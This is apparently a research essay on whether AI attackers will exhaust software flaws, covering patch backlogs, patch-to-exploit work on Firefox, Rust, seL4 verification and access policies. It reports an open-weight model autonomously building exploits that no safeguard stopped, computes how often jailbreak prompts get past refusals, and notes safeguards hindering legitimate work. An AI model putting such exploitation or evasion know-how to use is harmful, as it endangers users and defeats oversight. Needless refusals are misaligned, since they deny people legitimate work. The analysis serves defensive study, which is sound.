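Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the backlog grew by about 550 a month. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

They may do better than that, because patching has accelerated. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but nobody had confirmed as fixed. By November, the number of fixed flaws had tripled, but the number without a confirmed fix had more than doubled, so reports were arriving faster than maintainers could deal with them.

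The true backlog of vulnerabilities is smaller than it appears in the table. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug is not a vulnerability, as often happened at curl. They sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice.

But the table leaves out confirmed flaws that maintainers haven't heard about. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Someone else had already reported some of the other 4,147. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

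Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he writes that there is "something fishy about the data" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. In May, Anthropic partly explained the low number by saying that maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. That explanation is weaker for November, because maintainers had by then had more than 90 days to deal with all 1,596 reports they had received by May, and the total number of patches was still well below 1,596.

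Repairs can be much faster when an organisation finds the flaw in its own code. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it released a tool for this purpose. It says open-source repairs are slower mainly because the projects rely on volunteers and outside reports require coordination.

Large software makers also released more fixes. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of flaws, releasing patches more often, or both. Microsoft told customers to expect the number of patches to keep growing for some time, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number. In October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı,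 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. These companies have paid staff and working update systems, so their software probably gets safer faster than the open-source components that many of their products contain.

### What a visible fix tells attackers

Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. In the first part of the patch gap, before that release, every user still has the flawed version, so an attacker who recognises a security fix can attack any of them.

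*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI tested this in the autumn of 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. They wanted to imitate an attacker with little skill and limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that the version didn't yet include. The model then chose which flaws to use and combined them without help.

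The attack succeeded if opening a web page was enough to let the page read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. This could expose saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, though it doesn't give the attacker full control of the computer. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox tested, which were the current versions from September 17 to October 26. A user who installed every update as soon as it came out would still have been vulnerable throughout that period.

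Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They spent more than $100,000 in all on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to do some of that preparation too, so $1,000 is closer to the cost of repeating the attack than of developing it. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described the task to the model as a security exercise.

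Seeing the fixes made up for a large difference in skill. GLM 5.3 had been far behind the best model in the Windows kernel test, where it had no such hints. But the fixes alone were not enough against the most recent versions of Firefox, where GLM 5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with another flaw that nobody had published. A less capable model might have recognised the fix and still failed to get past Firefox's other defences.

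Skill still mattered against Chrome, too. The researchers spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks there, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

After the researchers reported the unpublished flaw, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, released on October 27. Two days later, Mozilla explained how it planned to make such attacks harder. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, writes that Mozilla will try to avoid periods when fixes for different layers of defence are visible at once but not yet widely installed. An attacker who gets a hint from one fix about how to take over the process that displays a page would then have to find a way out of its sandbox without a hint from another fix.

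To see why this could help, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting a flaw with a hint and a 5% chance of finding and exploiting one without. She gets through both layers 81% of the time if she has hints for both, but only 4.5% of the time if she has a hint for one.

Staggering fixes helps much less against an attacker who already has a secret flaw in one layer, because every visible fix in the other layer reveals the second flaw she needs. Something close to this happened in the experiment. The recent attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw, and repairing it helped more than changing the timing of fixes could have. Delaying a fix also gives more time to anyone who has found the flaw independently.

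Mozilla also withholds some tests that check whether a flaw has returned, because they can reveal how to trigger it. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla restricts access to bug reports until most users have received the update. Makers of closed software can also hide their source code, but Ament and colleagues expect this to protect them less over time. AI is getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code, and Anthropic has shown that Mythos could find what a Windows update had changed.

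The most direct remedy is to release fixes faster. For the Firefox patches Anthropic studied, the median time between a fix becoming visible in the source code and its release was 19 days. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly update, it would be visible for an average of three and a half days before release, which is still longer than the two days GLM 5.3 had to write an exploit. Users then need time to restart their browsers. Weekly updates greatly shorten the period of danger, but an attacker who checks the source code every day could still use part of it.

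### Organisations and devices that stay behind

Anthropic points out that Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their systems.

The number of known flaws a company has open at any time is roughly the rate at which fixes appear multiplied by the time the company takes to install them. If a product gets one serious fix every two weeks, a company that installs fixes after two days has a known serious flaw open about one-seventh of the time, while a company that takes 60 days has about four open at any moment. Attackers can always choose among flaws that the maker has already fixed but the slower company hasn't, so the abundance argument can hold for that company even if the exhaustion argument is right about the latest version of the code.

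Murphy and Stone argue that companies that patch late will need to become faster than today's best defenders, because attackers who use AI will write exploits sooner. They also doubt that many companies will act in time. Companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after an attack, and much of the damage from stolen data falls on customers, which gives companies less reason to prevent it. Many companies also use software written in-house, which no outside supplier will fix.

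Some computers can no longer run the repaired version. Tamindir reports that Firefox 159 doesn't work on Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14, or anything older. Mozilla directs people with those systems to an older edition of Firefox, which it will update only until March 2027. Any flaw discovered in that edition afterward will remain unrepaired for as long as people use it.

Attackers still target old devices. In November, someone inserted malicious code into scripts that the company Optimizely supplied to 178 organisations, including the BBC, HSBC and Zoom. Hackaday reports that the code sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to tools that exploit versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. Old phones can remain easy to attack even if the newest version is not, and this incident doesn't show that anyone can break into an up-to-date iPhone.

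Late patching makes it more plausible that attackers could compromise nearly all systems, if we count machines rather than products. Suppose 70% of machines have known flaws that any competent attacker can use, and the other 30% are up to date. An attacker who can break into 5% of the up-to-date machines can compromise 71.5% of all machines. One who can break into half of them can compromise 85%. The better attacker is ten times as successful against up-to-date machines, but her overall share is less than a fifth higher. An average over all machines can therefore make hacking skill look close to its ceiling when it still matters a great deal against the best-defended ones.

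The 70% in this example is invented, and counting machines with missing updates would overstate the real figure, because a machine with an unpatched flaw may not be exposed to it. Java4Shell affects only fairly recent versions of Java on certain Intel and AMD processors, so some servers are unaffected because their Java is too old. A server must also have used the faulty feature thousands of times before an attack can work, and Calif says each target needs a custom exploit. Many other flaws are in features that the owner has switched off or that nobody outside the building can reach.

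Defenders can take other measures when they can't patch quickly. Anthropic advises companies to use safer default settings, require a second proof of identity and keep detailed logs, because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Separating systems can also stop an intruder who gets into an old machine from reaching the rest. If a device can't accept updates, the owner has to replace it or restrict who can connect to it.

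## Software built to leave nothing to exploit

An owner who relies on patches is exposed again whenever someone finds a new flaw. Software with nothing to exploit would end that. Where every attack has to pass through such software, it would also put a ceiling on what attackers could achieve, because none could get past it, however skilled or well funded.

Engineers have three main ways to get closer to software with nothing to exploit. They can use programming languages that rule out memory errors, remove code that attackers can reach, and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification (formal verification). Formal verification can remove almost every kind of flaw, but so far only from small programs, whereas a memory-safe language removes one kind from a program of any size.

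### Languages that rule out memory errors

In C and C++, the programmer decides when to release a piece of memory and has to make sure nothing uses it afterwards. The high-severity flaw in curl came from this kind of mistake. In Rust, a newer language for the same sort of work, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. A Rust program also checks that an item exists before reading it from a list, and stops if it doesn't. An attacker may still be able to crash the program but can't overwrite neighbouring memory.

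Some code can't follow all of these rules, for example when it controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for some of the checks themselves.

The best measurements come from Google's data on Android. Memory flaws found there fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years (Google, 2024). Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reports in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. These figures predate the 2026 AI searches for flaws.

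Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code as it was. That brings the number of new memory flaws close to zero, and the old ones dwindle as people find and fix them. From 2019 to 2024, the yearly count fell by an average of about 26% a year.

Android contains roughly 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, but even with five, Rust's rate would be about a thousand times lower. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

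The one Rust flaw was in unsafe code in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Vander Stoep adds that Android's memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit. Such mitigations therefore remain useful in a program written mostly in safe code.

Rust also seems to save work. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Programmers may choose Rust for easier tasks, which would explain part of the difference. But if writing safer code takes no extra work, companies have a reason to adopt Rust even when they don't care much about security.

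The old code is still dangerous. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical memory flaw in C++ code that generates previews of videos and photos. An attacker might use the flaw to take over a phone without the owner doing anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the component dates to 2017 and that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix. Google hasn't said whether those versions have the flaw, and no exploit is public.

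Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw, which made up more than 80% of Android's total in 2025. A program that checks every memory access can still fail to check whether a user is allowed to read a file. Galea Curmi and Wilde's models found 265 flaws in Conduit, which is written in TypeScript, a language that already prevents most memory errors.

### Exposing less code

A flaw anywhere in an operating system's kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the code that needs unlimited access to the hardware. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over a driver doesn't automatically control the rest of the system.

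A microkernel may have 10,000 lines of code, while OpenAI's October search covered 2.8 million lines of Linux. With the same density of exploitable flaws, the microkernel would have about three. More skill could still help an attacker find those three, so making the kernel small doesn't by itself put a ceiling on hacking skill, but it does make verification feasible.

### How seL4's developers proved it correct

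seL4 is the best-known verified microkernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the original proof, which connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code itself.

Let *B*(*X*) be the set of everything that description *X* allows the kernel to do. The proof shows that

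*B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(executable specification) ⊆ *B*(abstract specification)

The C code can therefore do nothing that the abstract specification forbids. The proof covers every possible input, not just those somebody has tested. It implies, for example, that no program can subvert the kernel by sending it malformed requests or overflowing a buffer.

Proving invariants took 80% of the effort on the link between the two specifications. An invariant is a statement that must be true before and after every operation. For example, in a list whose items point both forwards and backwards, each backward link must lead to the right item. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and for each one it had to show that no operation anywhere in the kernel breaks it.

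The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked it. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on general tools and methods and 11 on seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only 6 person-years.

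Student projects and work on another version had found 16 defects before the main verification of the C code began. Verification then found 144 more, about one per 60 lines. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Researchers have since proved that, in some configurations, a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without permission or read its secrets through the channels the proof covers. For some processors, the proof extends to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

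The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no one has found a functional defect in the verified code of the seL4 kernel in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. People did find small defects in unverified parts of the kernel, so they were looking. The Foundation promotes seL4, but it also cites outside evidence about another verified program, the compiler CompCert. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could not find, in its central part, the kind of error they had found in every other compiler they tested.

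### The helicopter that a red team could not take over

A kernel is useful only as part of a larger system. The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested verified software in complete vehicles in its HACMS programme. A red team of professional attackers tried to take over a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the team easily took remote control of both vehicles at the start and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt the software over three 18-month phases, and the team attacked again after each one. It never managed to disrupt the rebuilt vehicles, although it had the source code and documents and had attended design meetings.

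*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains how the engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software without verifying all of it. They first moved the existing Linux-based system into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the system into isolated parts with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the critical parts to run without Linux, which removed a lot of exposed code. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws.

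The red team received full administrator rights on that Linux system, as if it had already broken in. To affect the flight, it had to get past seL4's isolation or send bad data through the permitted channel, where the receiving software checked the data. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

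Only a small part of the software had a full proof. The engineers wrote the communication and mission-control code in a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. The network component was written in ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could have altered messages but not forged a command, because the messages were encrypted. Only an informal argument connected the separate proofs to the security of the whole aircraft.

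These tests are the strongest evidence that a practical system can have a ceiling. The attackers had far more knowledge and access than an outsider would, and they still failed. However, Fisher, who started the programme, doesn't say how many hours they had. The goal was also narrow. The aircraft had to keep flying safely but could lose its camera, and the design did not try to prevent radio jamming. The work has continued in industry, where Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team has completed an initial integration of seL4 into software for flying missions.

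### What survives a proof

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to seL4's abstract specification and 200 to its executable one while proving that the two agreed, and about half of these changes related to design mistakes. The proof exposed those mistakes because the two specifications disagreed, so it could not have exposed a mistake that both contained. Schneier expects attackers to look for loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers never intended, and even a perfect proof leaves in place any loophole that the specification allows.

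A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware as parts assumed to be correct. For instance, the proof assumes that no device writes directly to memory in a harmful way. Many network cards and disks can write to memory, so a bad driver could use one to overwrite the kernel even if the verified code has no mistakes. Engineers have to verify such drivers or use hardware that restricts the device.

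Side channels reveal secrets through effects such as timing. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two programs share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of memory the other has used. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this kind of leak. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on "time protection", which is meant to close these timing channels, as ordinary memory protection blocks direct access to another program's memory.

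Misconfiguration can undo the protection too. seL4 keeps two programs apart only if nobody has given one of them permission to write to the other's memory. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of objects and permissions, too many to set reliably by hand. The seL4 developers therefore built tools that generate the settings from a simple plan and prove that the settings match the plan, though the plan itself can still be wrong.

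Stolen credentials work even if the specification, hardware and settings are all correct. The HACMS researchers proved that the vehicle would act on every authenticated message it received, so it would also act on messages from an intruder who had stolen the ground station's secret key.

More skill helps an attacker with all of these remaining routes, so a proof doesn't put a ceiling on hacking in general. It closes one route completely and makes the others more valuable to attackers. An AI would gain nothing against seL4's verified code by getting better at finding software flaws, but it might still break into the system by getting better at finding hardware faults or deceiving an operator.

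### Translating old code with AI

Most important software is already written in unsafe languages. In April 2026 Mozilla wrote that it could not stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, especially since Rust prevents only some kinds of flaws. A few weeks later, a much smaller project showed how quickly AI was changing the amount of work a rewrite takes.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves the programmer to manage memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

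He first worked with the model on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust and had it determine how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. In further rounds, the copies fixed compilation errors and test failures. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

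He merged the new version after it passed Bun's test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The suite makes more than a million checks. Because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one.

These tests mainly check that the program works, not that it withstands attack. Anthropic's security-review tool has since made 11 passes over the code, and the team addressed its findings. Fuzzers ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code, 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Sumner doesn't say how many of the findings were exploitable. The security checks he describes all came from Bun's own team and Anthropic's tools, so they are weaker evidence than an independent audit or a red-team attack. Nobody proved that the Rust version behaves like the original.

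The translation introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has fixed. One of them, copied from the old Zig code, shows the benefit of Rust. It could make the program write just past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had its bounds checks turned off, so it could have corrupted memory. The Rust version stopped instead.

Another mistake shows the limits of the compiler's checks. The model passed some memory to a C library that would need it later, but Rust released the memory immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewing model caught the problem before the merge. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is still in unsafe blocks. Bun also includes large C and C++ components, such as the engine that runs JavaScript, the encryption library and a database.

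Translating the 2.8 million lines of Linux that OpenAI searched would cost about $860,000 at Bun's price per line, less than OpenAI spent on its October search. The real cost would probably be much higher, because a kernel needs more unsafe code to control hardware and few old programs have tests as thorough as Bun's. Still, the estimate makes it harder to rule out large rewrites on cost alone.

### Writing proofs with AI

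Proof writing meets the two conditions that Heelan set for tasks AI can take over. A model can search for a proof by itself, and a checker can quickly test whether each attempt is valid. Unless the checker has a flaw, it will reject a false proof, so people don't have to read 200,000 lines of proof to trust the result. They still have to read the specification, because a model could make its task easier by proving something weaker than they wanted.

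AI would have to reduce the labour of verification enormously. Verifying seL4's 7,500 lines took 11 person-years. At that rate, 2.8 million lines of Linux would take about 4,100 person-years, and 41 would remain even if AI did 99% of the work. Both figures are probably too low, since the work can grow faster than the code. New features add invariants that every operation in the kernel has to preserve.

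Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a feature that changed less than 5% of seL4's code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. For a small independent feature, the repair took less than a week. A program that changes every day would need AI to repair its proofs almost as fast as programmers, or other AI models, change the code.

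### Whether complexity will outrun verification

Some people believe that unhackable computers are possible, and the seL4 microkernel and the helicopter that used it lend considerable support to that view. Defenders can put untrusted code in isolated compartments and prove that the isolation holds, without having to verify every line. AI could reduce the work of both writing the proofs and rewriting the software.

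The opposing view is that people write code faster than anyone can verify it. Suppose a system starts with a million unverified lines and grows by 100,000 lines a year, while its developers verify 50,000 a year. After ten years they have verified a quarter of the code, but the unverified part has grown to 1.5 million lines. This may not matter much if all the new code sits in isolated compartments, but if security depends on that code, the system becomes harder to trust every year.

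Much therefore depends on how many systems can confine their security to a small core. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that its method is less useful when security depends on many or very large trusted components, or when the system's structure changes while it runs. A helicopter's computer has a fixed structure and a few critical functions, but a browser has to run programs from strangers, keep websites isolated from each other, and decide what each may do with the user's files, camera and passwords. Those requirements are much harder to state in a short specification, and proving that the browser meets them is harder still.

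Mozilla warned that AI-written programs may grow beyond human comprehension, and it calls comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems. Sumner tried to preserve it by having the model follow the old Zig code closely, so that anyone who understood that version could understand the Rust one. He left deeper changes for later.

Formal verification could partly answer Mozilla's concern, because people can rely on code they don't understand if they understand what a checker has proved about it. seL4's abstract specification is about a third as long as its C code when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts. The specification for a program with thousands of features could become too long for anyone to follow. A checker would still confirm that the code matched it, but nobody could be sure that the specification described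 a secure program.

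## What the answer implies for the cyber risk of advanced AI

If developers learn to isolate and verify important code faster than other people write new code, the danger from skilled attackers will eventually pass. If they don't, the danger may persist or return with every new AI model. AI companies and governments have had to choose policies without knowing which will happen.

The number of successful break-ins in a year is roughly *K* × *n* × *P*, where *K* is the number of attackers with the necessary skill, *n* is the number of targets each attacker tries, and *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A ceiling on skill limits only *P*, so AI could still make break-ins much more common by raising *K* and *n*.

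### If attackers can soon break into nearly everything

If *P* reaches 95%, even a perfect model could raise the number of break-ins by only about 5% through greater skill. But if the number of attackers with a good enough model rose from 10 to 1,000, break-ins would increase a hundredfold. The danger therefore begins with the first model that reaches this level and grows as similar models spread. The most important date is the release of an open-weight model this good, because nobody can take it back.

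In this case, having the best model gives an attacker little advantage, since the second-best model can also break in. Smarter AI mainly makes attacks faster, stealthier and cheaper. Defenders gain most from measures that still help after a break-in or that remove the target. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists several that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends, such as keeping tested backups, isolating compromised machines, and taking old systems offline if their owners can't patch or monitor them.

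### If hardened code keeps separating attackers

The owner of the best model can then break into systems that others secured with weaker models. Suppose defenders have used last year's model to find and fix flaws in their code. An attacker with that same model might succeed 2% of the time, and one with this year's model 50% of the time. The danger returns with each new model and lasts until defenders have used that model to search their code and installed the fixes. Smarter AI adds a great deal to the risk because it lets attackers break into the best-defended targets, which are often the most valuable.

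AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence for this case. It describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

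The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) summarises RAND's scale of attackers, in which even an amateur has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for about six such runs. The cost would therefore not keep amateurs out of a network like this one, but they would need a model without safeguards, like the one AISI had.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons not to apply the result directly to real companies. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions may partly explain why the newer models succeeded, but they don't obviously explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

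The advantage goes first to the company that trains the best model, then to its customers and to any state that steals a copy. Early access and restricted features are meant to stop outsiders from misusing the model, but they don't protect against misuse by the company itself or a government that controls it.

### If flaws run out or proofs become cheap

The danger is then temporary, lasting from when attackers get models that can exploit today's software until repaired or verified software runs on the machines that matter. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* predicts more danger in the short term, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and because many systems can't take patches or never get them. In the long term, Schneier expects developers to use AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, which would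 give defenders the advantage. Wiblin likewise looks forward to much better security "once we get past this intermediate period".

Neither of them says how long the transition will last. Smarter AI could shorten it by finding the last flaws sooner, provided defenders use it before attackers do. But old equipment limits how much any model can shorten it. If owners replace their industrial controllers every 15 years, two-thirds of today's controllers will still be running in five years, even if all new software is flawless from tomorrow.

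Once the repaired software is in place, smarter AI helps attackers only with other routes, such as deceiving staff.

### How long a head start lasts

Early access helps defenders most while attackers have no comparable model without safeguards. An open-weight release can end that period, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

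The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the newer GLM-5.3 performs as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

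This gap in ability is fairly small. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, Help Net Security reported. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can. This difference may not matter against a company with neglected defenses, but it could decide whether an attack on a well-defended one succeeds.

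The open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI found the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Repairs often take longer than the four-month head start. The usual 90 days of private reporting can use up three-quarters of that time, leaving users a month to install the fix. Firefox, with its weekly updates, can manage this easily, but many companies can't. Open-source projects are slower still. More than five months later, Anthropic knew of patches for at most about 39% of the flaws it had reported to maintainers by May 22. The NCSC now advises organisations to address flaws "within hours, not days".

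If stronger attackers keep finding flaws in hardened code that weaker ones miss, defenders face this race again with every new model. Suppose defenders get a much better model every six months, attackers get its equivalent five months later, and defenders need eight months from when they get the model to repair the flaws it finds. Attackers can then exploit unrepaired flaws for three months out of every six. If defenders cut their repair time to five months, they eliminate this exposure, but if they take eleven months or more, the exposure is continuous.

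The head start can also be shorter than these estimates. An attacker may steal a closed model or get around its safeguards, and published fixes can give a weaker model the hints it needs, as they did when GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox.

### Early access for defenders

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had such a model. Schneier thinks Anthropic was presenting a necessary restriction as a virtue, because the model was very expensive to run and the company did not seem to have the resources for a general release. He adds that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable, and OpenAI had made that model generally available by mid-May. A company can therefore give defenders a head start only until another company releases a similar model. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and did much worse than Mythos Preview in some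 tests of exploiting flaws, so some of the head start remained.

Wiblin thinks Anthropic could probably have given the public safe access to Mythos Preview with strict guardrails, and he wants the company to widen access as soon as practical. He points out that if GPT-5.5 is as good as Mythos Preview, people should worry more, because these abilities are spreading faster.

Giving defenders early access to new AI models works best if flaws run out, because each repair then permanently reduces the number left for attackers to find. If more skilled attackers keep finding flaws in hardened code that less skilled ones miss, early access still helps, but companies have to repeat the work with each new model. If attackers can break into nearly everything whatever defenders do, repairing individual flaws achieves little, although fixing a flaw that millions of machines share could still prevent a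 very large attack.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the usual screening of cyber requests, for work such as finding flaws and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits and testing systems by attacking them. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key.

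OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% of the time with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Daybreak Red, did so 95% of the time. Defenders with Blue therefore get almost no more help with this kind of work than the public does.

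Some security researchers object to this. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that they feel disadvantaged against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A defender who only wants to find and fix flaws in her own code may not need to build exploit chains. But if she has more reported flaws than she can fix, working exploits would show her which ones are dangerous. The objection is therefore strongest where the capacity to fix flaws is limited, as it is in open-source projects.

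### Restricted features for everyone else

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 tries. The real chance may be much lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and uses separate programs to screen requests. A whole attack also needs many answers, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attacker.

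The safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reports that, in protecting critical infrastructure, OpenAI does not try to block every risky request, because that would also hinder legitimate security work.

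If attackers with any good model can break into nearly everything, restricting closed models delays the danger only until an open-weight model catches up. If software flaws eventually run out, a delay of a few months may be worth much more, because defenders can use it to make permanent repairs. If stronger models keep breaking hardened code that weaker ones can't, companies will need to restrict each new model for as long as models keep improving.

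### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI rates its models' abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which also determines what safeguards they need. It rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if the model meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and write working exploits for them, and it can do this in many critical systems that are in real use and well hardened.
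- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The rating below Critical is High. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* describes a High model as able to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully help with complex and stealthy espionage. To be rated Critical, a model must succeed against many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack by itself.

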